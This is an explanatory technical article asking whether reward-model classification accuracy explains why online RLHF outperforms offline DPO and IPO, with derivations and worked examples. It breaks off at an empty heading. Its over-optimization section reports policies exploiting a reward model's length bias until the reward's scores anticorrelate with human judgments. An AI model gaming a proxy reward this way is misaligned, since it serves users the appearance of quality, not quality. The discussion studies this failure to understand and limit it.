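# Implicit and explicit reward models: does classification accuracy explain why online RLHF beats offline preference learning?

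## Two routes from preference pairs to a trained policy

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the better one more likely. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. Developers have then trained it further on prompts with good responses, often written by people, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning. Researchers then call the model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

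A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for advice before his first date. One model's summary mentions that he is nervous and will be cycling to the beach, while another model's summary leaves out both facts. Labelers chose between summaries like these. Labelers can also rank several responses at once, as they did for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs.

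Such labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some labelers' choices, and these models correctly predicted other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. An accuracy of around 70% is therefore close to the rate at which people agree with each other, though it would be low for many other classification tasks.

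To learn from the pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each response to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This is binary classification. The formula is a simplification, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues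 (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it is hard to defend when a dataset pools the choices of many raters, though they also use it for most of their analysis.

### The online route

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference pairs to train a separate reward model, then trains the policy to score well under that model. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Developers take a copy of the supervised model, replace its output layer with a linear layer that yields a single number, and train it on the preference pairs with the classification loss above. The result is an explicit reward model.
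2. They start the policy from the supervised model and sample fresh responses from it.
3. The reward model gives each of these responses a score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The loop then goes back to sampling.

The policy does not chase the score without limit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in this form:

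maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses y that the policy π produces for prompts x. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, normally the supervised model. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. In practice, developers subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each response, so a response that is ten times as probable under π as under π_ref loses about 2.3β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

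In online RLHF, "online" means that the policy generates new responses during training. People do not label these responses while the loop runs, so the reward model is the loop's only source of information about human preferences. InstructGPT's reward model learned from labelers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Developers can repeat the whole cycle with new human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did so to a limited extent, but most of their comparisons were of responses from supervised policies.

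### The offline route

Offline learning uses neither a separate reward model nor responses sampled during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same supervised model and the same pairs. For each pair, it computes the probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy. It then updates the policy to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a larger update where the current ordering is wrong. Training on this fixed dataset produces the final policy. IPO, a closely related method, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss.

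The policy thus generates text and also scores each response. The score, called the implicit reward, depends on how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference policy.

DPO's appeal is mostly practical. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it holds two models in memory at once instead of the four that classic RLHF requires. In early experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

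In the textbook version of the recipe, the stored responses come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. For those datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between that policy and the data. In both cases, the dataset stays fixed as training changes the policy.

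### Win rate, KL budget and over-optimization

The usual measure of a trained policy is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its output to that of a fixed baseline. In the Reddit experiments, the baseline was the original poster's own summary. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Win rates depend on both the judge and the baseline, so they are seldom comparable across studies. They can also depend on style. The feedback-trained policies wrote longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their win rate against the reference summaries fell by about 5 percentage points.

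A win rate also doesn't measure how far training moved the policy from the reference policy. Researchers measure this with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses and is zero when the two policies are identical. For example, best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If one method reaches a higher win rate than another at the same divergence, it has improved more for the same change from the reference policy.

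Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, because a policy can drift in directions that don't affect reward. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. The warning also applies to comparisons of online and offline training, though less strongly where both use the same loss.

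A budget is necessary because a reward model is only a proxy for human preference, and optimizing too hard against it makes the output worse, a problem called over-optimization. The summarization reward models, for example, were biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries whether or not the extra words help. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

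Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge (the "gold" model), and its labels served to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward of policies trained by reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The curve rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more data.

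Offline training has the same problem even though it involves no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to the win rates of offline methods, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simple quadratic fit. The right KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this relationship for a stylized case in which the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Doubling the data therefore justifies increasing the budget by only about 0.7 nats. The paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the law closely.

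### The puzzle and the proposed explanation

Both routes start from the same preference pairs. The reward model is a function of those pairs, and it provides the only labels for the fresh responses in the online loop. By the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. The difficulty, as Swamy and colleagues describe it, is that going through a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. The upper bound of Aouad and colleagues supports this within their model, because it holds for any policy that learns from M comparisons, with or without a proxy in between.

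Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the advantage of online training is easy to explain because the learner receives true rewards for what it tries. In RLHF it receives only a model's estimates, yet online training has often performed better than offline training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss online and offline on four datasets and found that online training generally did better at equal KL divergence. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons with the same outcome. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the weaker claim that online learning may often do better, and adds that there are still good reasons to work on offline methods.

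One natural explanation is that the separate reward model is simply the better classifier. A policy that DPO has trained is a classifier of pairs too, but perhaps a less accurate one, in which case the online policy learns from a sharper signal. Tang and colleagues state this as a hypothesis with two parts:

1. Explicit reward models classify preference pairs more accurately than policies do.
2. The difference in accuracy accounts, at least in part, for the difference in win rates.

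A reward model might classify held-out pairs ten points more accurately than the policy does, yet online training might owe its lead to something else. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers one alternative explanation. Stored pairs carry no labels for responses outside the dataset, so offline training may shift probability onto those responses. On this account, the problem is how the training constrains the policy.

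The two claims also need different kinds of evidence. Accuracy alone can settle the first. It can be measured in controlled experiments that fit both kinds of classifier to the same pairs, or taken from benchmark scores of released models, which usually differ in training data and model size as well. The second claim needs accuracy and win rate from the same training runs, and experiments that change only the reward model or only the sampling are better evidence still.

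### Three differences at once

Most published comparisons change several things at once. A study that compares RLHF with PPO to offline DPO varies the form of the classifier, the source of the responses, and the loss, so a higher win rate for RLHF could come from any of the three.

| Procedure | Classifier fitted to the human pairs | Source of the training responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Explicit reward model | Current policy | Reinforcement learning on scores |
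| Offline DPO or IPO | The policy, through its implicit reward | Fixed dataset | Pairwise |
| Online DPO or IPO | Explicit reward model or pairwise preference model | Current policy | Pairwise |

The last row describes a hybrid. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, a separate model picks a winner and a loser, and the policy trains on that pair with the ordinary DPO or IPO loss. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places this family between the other two because the signal is still a preference, but the responses come from the current policy. Both Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues compare the hybrid with the offline version because this holds the loss constant.

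Online DPO still differs from offline DPO in both the source of its responses and the classifier that labels them. Fresh responses have no human labels, so in the standard set-up an explicit model labels them. Online DPO's lead over offline DPO therefore does not show which of the two changes is responsible. Explicit and implicit reward models also differ in more than one way. An explicit reward model scores a response as a whole, whereas the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and is tied to a reference policy. The separate model that Tang and colleagues use is instead a pairwise preference model that reads both responses together, and they suggest that a reward model that scores one response at a time would give a more carefully controlled comparison.

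## How a policy and a reward model each classify a pair

An explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy can start as copies of the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two then differ only in how they compute the reward. A language model has two parts. The backbone, a large neural network, turns a sequence of tokens into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers. An output matrix converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function then turns those scores into next-token probabilities. The policy keeps both parts, while the usual explicit reward model keeps the backbone and replaces the output matrix.

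### Explicit classifiers

The replacement is a single list of weights, u, as long as the hidden representation. The backbone processes the prompt x followed by the whole response y and produces the representation h(x, y). The reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Training adjusts both u and the backbone. To classify a pair, developers run the model once on each response and compare the two scores. Because the model scores each response separately, it places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which can't represent a cycle in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scale's zero point is arbitrary. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers have often shifted the scores to average zero over the dataset, which reduces the variance of the reward.

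A pairwise preference model takes in the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Tang and colleagues train theirs to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ideally, the trained model would output the true preference probability for every pair, whether or not the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. It is therefore more expressive than a model that scores one response at a time.

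Its weakness is that the order of the responses can affect the answer. Tang and colleagues randomized the order during training, but some bias remained, and they found that online training could easily exploit it. They therefore ran the model in both orders and compared the results. Suppose it gives A a 60% chance of winning when A comes first, and gives B a 55% chance when B comes first. Each response is favored when it comes first, but A's 60% is higher than B's 55%, so A wins.

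A generative judge keeps the output matrix. Its prompt contains the original request, one response, and a question about whether the response is good. The reward is the probability of the token "Yes", whereas the implicit reward uses the probability of the response itself. Like the linear layer, the judge scores each response separately. Razin and colleagues treat it as a variant of the explicit reward model, and their main conclusions about explicit models held for it too.

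### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO's reward comes from the KL-penalized objective that RLHF maximizes. For a given reward function r, one can write down the policy that maximizes this objective exactly. First define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where the sum runs over every possible response to the prompt. Then define the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

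r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger.

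Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The reweighted values are 0.8 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48, so Z is about 2.28 and the optimal probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.65. From these probabilities, β log(π*/π_ref) is about −0.41 for the first response and 0.59 for the second. These values differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, but each is lower than the original reward by β log Z, which is about 0.41.

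With real text, nobody can add up Z, because the sum covers every possible sequence of tokens. This makes the formula for π* hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues used the inverted formula instead. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, let

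Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

This is the difference between the two log-ratios. The probability that y_w beats y_l is then σ(βΔ), and the classification loss becomes

L_DPO = average over pairs of −log σ(βΔ)

The DPO loss is the loss of an explicit reward model with the linear layer's score replaced by the implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Computing the implicit reward requires the log-probability of the response under both the policy and the reference policy. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

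In principle, dropping β log Z(x) loses nothing, because two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such functions contains exactly one member in the implicit form, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. An implicit reward can therefore express any preferences that an explicit Bradley-Terry reward can. The proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, so it doesn't show which form a real network learns more accurately from a limited set of pairs.

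The gradient of the loss weights each pair by βσ(−βΔ), which scales both the upward push on log π(y_w|x) and the downward push on log π(y_l|x). This weight is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is zero. It approaches β for pairs that the implicit reward orders incorrectly by a wide margin, and zero for pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

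### IPO's squared loss

The DPO loss on a pair never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) identifies this as a source of overfitting. If judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite gap between their rewards, and the optimal policy then gives the other response zero probability, however large β is. Preferences can look unanimous in a small dataset when they aren't, because the few labels collected for a pair may all agree even if only 80% of judges would choose the first response.

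Explicit reward models are trained on the same labels, but Azar and colleagues observe that in practice these models underfit them. Their scores stay finite, which helps keep the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says the result can be an under-regularized policy that converges to deterministic choices.

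IPO therefore changes what the policy maximizes. In place of an unbounded Bradley-Terry reward, it uses the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy, which can't exceed 1. The KL penalty stays the same, and a similar derivation leads to a loss on stored pairs:

L_IPO = average over pairs of (Δ − 1/(2β))²

The target of 1/(2β) comes from using each pair in both orders. The target for the log-ratio difference is 1/β when the preferred response comes first and 0 when the rejected response comes first. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these targets.

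In an appendix, Tang and colleagues write both losses as functions of z = βΔ. DPO minimizes log(1 + e^(−z)), and IPO minimizes (z − 1/2)², which is the loss above multiplied by β². Their main text gives the IPO target as β/2 instead of 1/(2β), apparently by mistake. They describe a larger β as stronger regularization, but a target of β/2 would move the policy further from the reference as β grew. The original derivation by Azar and colleagues and the restatement in *Explicit Preference Optimization* both use 1/(2β).

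Tang and colleagues use β = 0.1 as their baseline, which makes the target 5. The IPO loss is then lowest when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is e⁵ ≈ 148 times what it was under the reference policy. The loss rises again if the ratio grows beyond that.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy. Judges always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% for every value of β. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. They also trained small policies over three possible actions on a few recorded preferences. Regardless of β, DPO pushed the probability of an action that won all its comparisons towards 100%, and that of an action that never won towards 0%. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularization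 was strong.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Researchers use two measures of how well a policy classifies pairs. One, reward accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets a higher reward than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer. The definition applies to both explicit and implicit rewards, so researchers can compare the two directly.

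For a policy, the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response exactly when Δ is positive, or equivalently when

log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] > log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The coefficient β has dropped out, so it affects training but not how the finished policy classifies a pair. Tang and colleagues use this rule to classify pairs with their policies. The rule measures the policy's change from the reference. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero, every pair is a tie, and reward accuracy is 50%.

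Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which π(y_w|x) is at least as large as π(y_l|x), leaving out the reference policy. Before training, it equals the reference policy's ranking accuracy, which may be well above or below 50%. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy because a deployed model samples from π, not from the ratio of π to π_ref, but they don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

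Ranking accuracy is affected by response length, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower probabilities, even though they are usually the preferred ones. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it is unclear how to sample from a policy normalized in this way, so the corrected accuracy may have little bearing on the text a model produces. Chen and colleagues report accuracy with and without the correction.

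### One pair on which the two measures disagree

This invented example uses a single preference pair and sets β to 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al. The log-probabilities are plausible in size for responses of a few dozen tokens.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −45 | −5 |
| Log-probability after training | −52 | −50 | −2 |
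| Change | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The implicit reward is higher for the preferred response by 0.3, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the trained policy still gives the rejected response e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one, down from 148 times under the reference policy.

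The preferred response has also become about 7.4 times less probable. DPO's update pushes its probability up, but also pushes the rejected response's probability down. Both use the same network weights, so pushing the rejected response down can lower the preferred response too, by enough to outweigh the upward push. Tang and colleagues observed such falls during training.

Training has lowered the DPO loss on this pair from −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693 to −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554, but the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. The reward margin would have to reach 0.5, a loss of about 0.474, for the policy to rank it correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that a loss of 0.6 or less guarantees a correct ranking when the reference policy already ranks the pair correctly, but the reference policy ranks this pair incorrectly.

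IPO would have a similar problem with the pair. Its target for Δ is 5 at this β. The reference policy favors the rejected response by 5, so a policy with zero IPO loss would make the two responses equally probable. If the reference policy had favored the rejected response by 6, a policy with zero loss would still rank the pair incorrectly.

### What the loss leaves open

For each pair, both losses depend on the policy only through Δ, a difference of log-ratios on two stored responses, so they don't directly constrain what the policy will generate. In the example, the trained log-probabilities could have been −47 and −45, or −60 and −58, instead of −52 and −50. In all three cases, Δ is 3 and the DPO loss is 0.554. But the preferred response is 20 times as probable as under the reference policy in the first alternative, and about 22,000 times less probable in the second. *Preference as Reward,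 Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies the same limitation in DPO and IPO: their losses control the ratio between the two probabilities but don't keep either one close to its value under the reference policy.

The stored responses also make up almost none of what a policy generates. In the example, the reference policy gives the two responses a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The loss on this pair contains no term for any other response. Training still changes the probabilities of other responses, because the same network weights determine them all, but the direction of the change depends on how the network generalizes. The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, is an average over responses that the policy itself generates. DPO's derivation starts from that penalty, but its loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset.

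Azar and colleagues give a minimal example of the resulting ambiguity for IPO. The three possible responses are equally probable under the reference policy, but the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then determines only the ratio between the first two probabilities. If the best ratio is 3 to 1, the probabilities could be 0.75, 0.25 and 0, or 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Both policies minimize the loss and classify the stored pair correctly, but the second almost always produces a response that nobody has judged. Azar and colleagues prove that if the reference policy and the data-generating policy can produce exactly the same responses, the IPO solution is unique among policies confined to those responses. A finite set of pairs can't cover all possible texts in this way.

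Razin and colleagues prove a related result for tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ even though the policy's total probability of answering correctly has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β) over the reference policy. For a margin of 0.3 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 20. Correct answers that are extremely rare under the reference policy can therefore remain extremely rare under a policy that classifies perfectly.

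Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters. On pairs held out from training, the implicit reward models averaged 99.3% accuracy and the explicit ones averaged 98.0%. When the same implicit models had to generate routes, they produced no valid cycles, even for the networks in their training data.

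## What theory predicts about the two routes

Under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. Several theorists have relaxed those conditions one at a time to find out when one route does better. In their small examples, we can also check whether the better policy, or the reward behind it, classifies more accurately.

### The ideal case

The ideal case rests on four conditions:

- Judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward r*.
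- The supply of labelled pairs is unlimited, and the pairs cover every possible response.
- The reward model's network can represent r*, and the policy's network can represent the best policy for r*.
- Training finds the exact optimum of its loss.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, measure a policy by its value, the average true reward minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that both routes reach the highest possible value under these conditions. In RLHF, the reward model recovers r* up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning then maximizes the right objective. In DPO, the average loss on a pair is lowest when σ(βΔ) equals the true share of judges who prefer the first response. At that minimum, the gap in implicit reward equals the gap in true reward, which only the best policy achieves for every pair.

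In the earlier example with two responses (reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.5), RLHF's best policy had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Judges prefer the second response σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time, and DPO fits this rate when βΔ = 1, or Δ = 2. This multiplies the odds of the second response by e², from 0.25 to about 1.85, which gives the same probabilities as RLHF.

The implicit reward of this policy orders every pair correctly. Tang and colleagues derive the same result for IPO, where the difference between two responses' implicit rewards equals the difference between their chances of beating a response from the dataset. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the response with the higher true reward is more likely to beat any given response, so the implicit reward's accuracy is 100%. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of judges. If 73% of judges prefer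 one response, a classifier can match at most 73% of the individual labels on that pair, on average.

In the ideal case, then, an explicit reward model is no more accurate than an implicit one, and online training achieves no higher value than offline training. Any gap must arise because at least one of the ideal conditions fails.

The assumption of full coverage does not hold in practice. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated its dataset. Tang and colleagues trained a strong policy with online IPO for 4,000 steps, collected a dataset from it, and ran offline IPO on that dataset. Performance barely rose as the KL divergence grew. They suggest that the prediction failed because the strong policy's responses covered only a small part of the space of possible texts.

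### When the policy class is too small

A network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some probability distributions, which together form its policy class. Shi and colleagues show that if this class excludes the best policy but the reward model can represent r*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.

Their example has one prompt and three responses: A and B, which each have a reward of 1, and C, which has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, t, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore lowers that of B, and vice versa.

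RLHF learns the true rewards and then finds the best t. With β = 0.1, this is about 10 (or −10, by symmetry), which gives A a probability of 99.995% and the policy a value of 0.89. DPO fits t to the judges' choices. Comparing A with C favors a positive t, comparing B with C favors a negative t equally strongly, and the tie between A and B favors zero. DPO therefore sets t = 0 and returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.67. This result holds for any β and any reward for the two good responses.

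The explicit reward model is the better classifier here. It orders both A–C and B–C correctly, while DPO's implicit reward is zero for all three responses and scores 50% if ties count as half. The policy that RLHF produces has a very different value from DPO's policy, but it also scores 50%, because its implicit reward correctly places A above C and incorrectly places C above B.

Fresh responses don't necessarily help DPO in this case. Shi and colleagues changed the rewards to 12, 12 and 0, set β to 1 and kept t between −2 and 2. They gave online DPO true preference labels and a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. Online DPO still converged to the offline solution, t = 0, which has a value of 8, while the best available policy has a value of about 9.9.

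Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token before the later ones exist. The best policy's choice depends on a quantity q*, which equals r* for the last token. For any earlier token,

q*(token) = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)]

where the average is over the next tokens that the reference policy might choose. The policy must therefore represent the reward mixed with the reference policy's behavior, which can be much more complicated than the reward alone. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of the online advantage also starts from rewards that are simpler than the policies they imply.

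Shi and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using harmlessness scores from a separate GPT-2 model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF outperformed online DPO. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect in a small model, but RLHF didn't have to learn its reward from preference pairs.

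### When the reward class is too small

RLHF is at a disadvantage if the limit applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can be any distribution over A, B and C, but the reward model must give C the average of its scores for A and B. By the same symmetry as before, the best fit gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning returns the reference policy. DPO uses no separate reward model, so it finds the best policy, which gives C a probability of only 0.002%.

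With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the values are:

| What the limit applies to | Value of RLHF's policy | Value of DPO's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy class only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward class only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both classes, with the same limit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. When Shi and colleagues weakened the reward model in their GPT-2 experiments by training only its last block and linear layer, online DPO outperformed RLHF.

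### When both classes are too small

If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, both routes again reach the same policy, even though neither can represent the true reward. The reward model and the implicit reward minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they are the same function. Sampling fresh responses therefore gives RLHF no advantage in this case, because it scores them with a reward that DPO has already found.

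Online DPO can still beat both. Shi and colleagues keep the one-number policy, with t between −2 and 2 and β = 1, and set the rewards of A, B and C to 24, 12 and 0. Training on comparisons of B with C lowers t, while training on the other two comparisons raises it. If the dataset contains all three equally often, offline DPO settles at t ≈ 0.75, with a value of about 15.6. In online DPO, B becomes rarer as t rises, so training includes fewer comparisons of B with C and they lower t less. The policy therefore reaches t = 2, with a value of about 20.3.

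Both policies rank A above C and C above B, so they classify the same two of the three pairs correctly. The gain in value comes entirely from the pairs that training emphasizes.

In the analysis, this advantage depends on online DPO receiving the true preferences between fresh responses, as if people had judged them. The usual hybrid doesn't have those labels. If the labels instead followed the probabilities of a model trained on the stored pairs, and that model had the same limits as the policy, the policy could reproduce those probabilities exactly. Online DPO would then return to the offline solution.

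When one class is larger than the other but neither contains the truth, either route can produce the better policy. In one of the paper's examples, the policy again depends on t, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The reward class contains only the function corresponding to t = 1. This function has a higher classification loss on the judges' choices than DPO's constant reward, but RLHF's policy is better, with a value of 0.73 against DPO's 0.67.

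Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the performance gap reflects a difference in reward quality. They show that improving a policy's true value corresponds to reducing the squared error in reward gaps, averaged over responses that the resulting policy would produce. This account of quality differs from reward accuracy on stored pairs, which uses only the sign of each gap and is often measured on responses from other policies.

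### When pairs are scarce

Even if both networks can represent the truth, one may need more pairs to learn it. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. Each token has d features, and the reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of them, a small fraction. A reward model can exploit this sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

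A policy can't exploit it in the same way. Its preference for a first token must also reflect the rewards of the second tokens that are likely to follow, and this can involve all d features. With n pairs, Shi and colleagues bound the average squared error in the reward gaps:

- For the explicit reward model, the error is at most of order √(k log d / n).
- For DPO's implicit reward, the error is at least of order d/n.

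If d = 1,000 and k = 5, and we ignore the unknown constants, the bounds with 10,000 pairs are about 0.06 for the reward model and 0.10 for DPO. With 100,000 pairs, they are about 0.02 and 0.01, so they no longer show that DPO is worse. The theorem shows a gap between the two routes only when n is below roughly d²/(k log d), or 29,000 pairs in this example. A second theorem extends the result to the value of the final policies, but its bound for RLHF shrinks only with the fourth root of n. If we also ignore factors that depend on the dataset, this theorem shows a gap only below about 3,000 pairs.

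The construction also favors the reward model in other ways. It fixes the second token's weights at their true values, and every response in the dataset repeats one token twice. It also uses a penalty that exploits sparsity, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't include. In simpler linear models whose features describe the response as a whole, Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of pairs required. Razin and colleagues' theorems on generalization give a separate reason to expect implicit rewards to be less accurate on new responses.

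Shi and colleagues also trained explicit and implicit reward models from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once with labels for the better response and once for the safer one. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. The explicit models did better than the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. This supports the claim that explicit reward models classify better when data is scarce, but it doesn't isolate sparsity as the cause.

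### DPO as a projection

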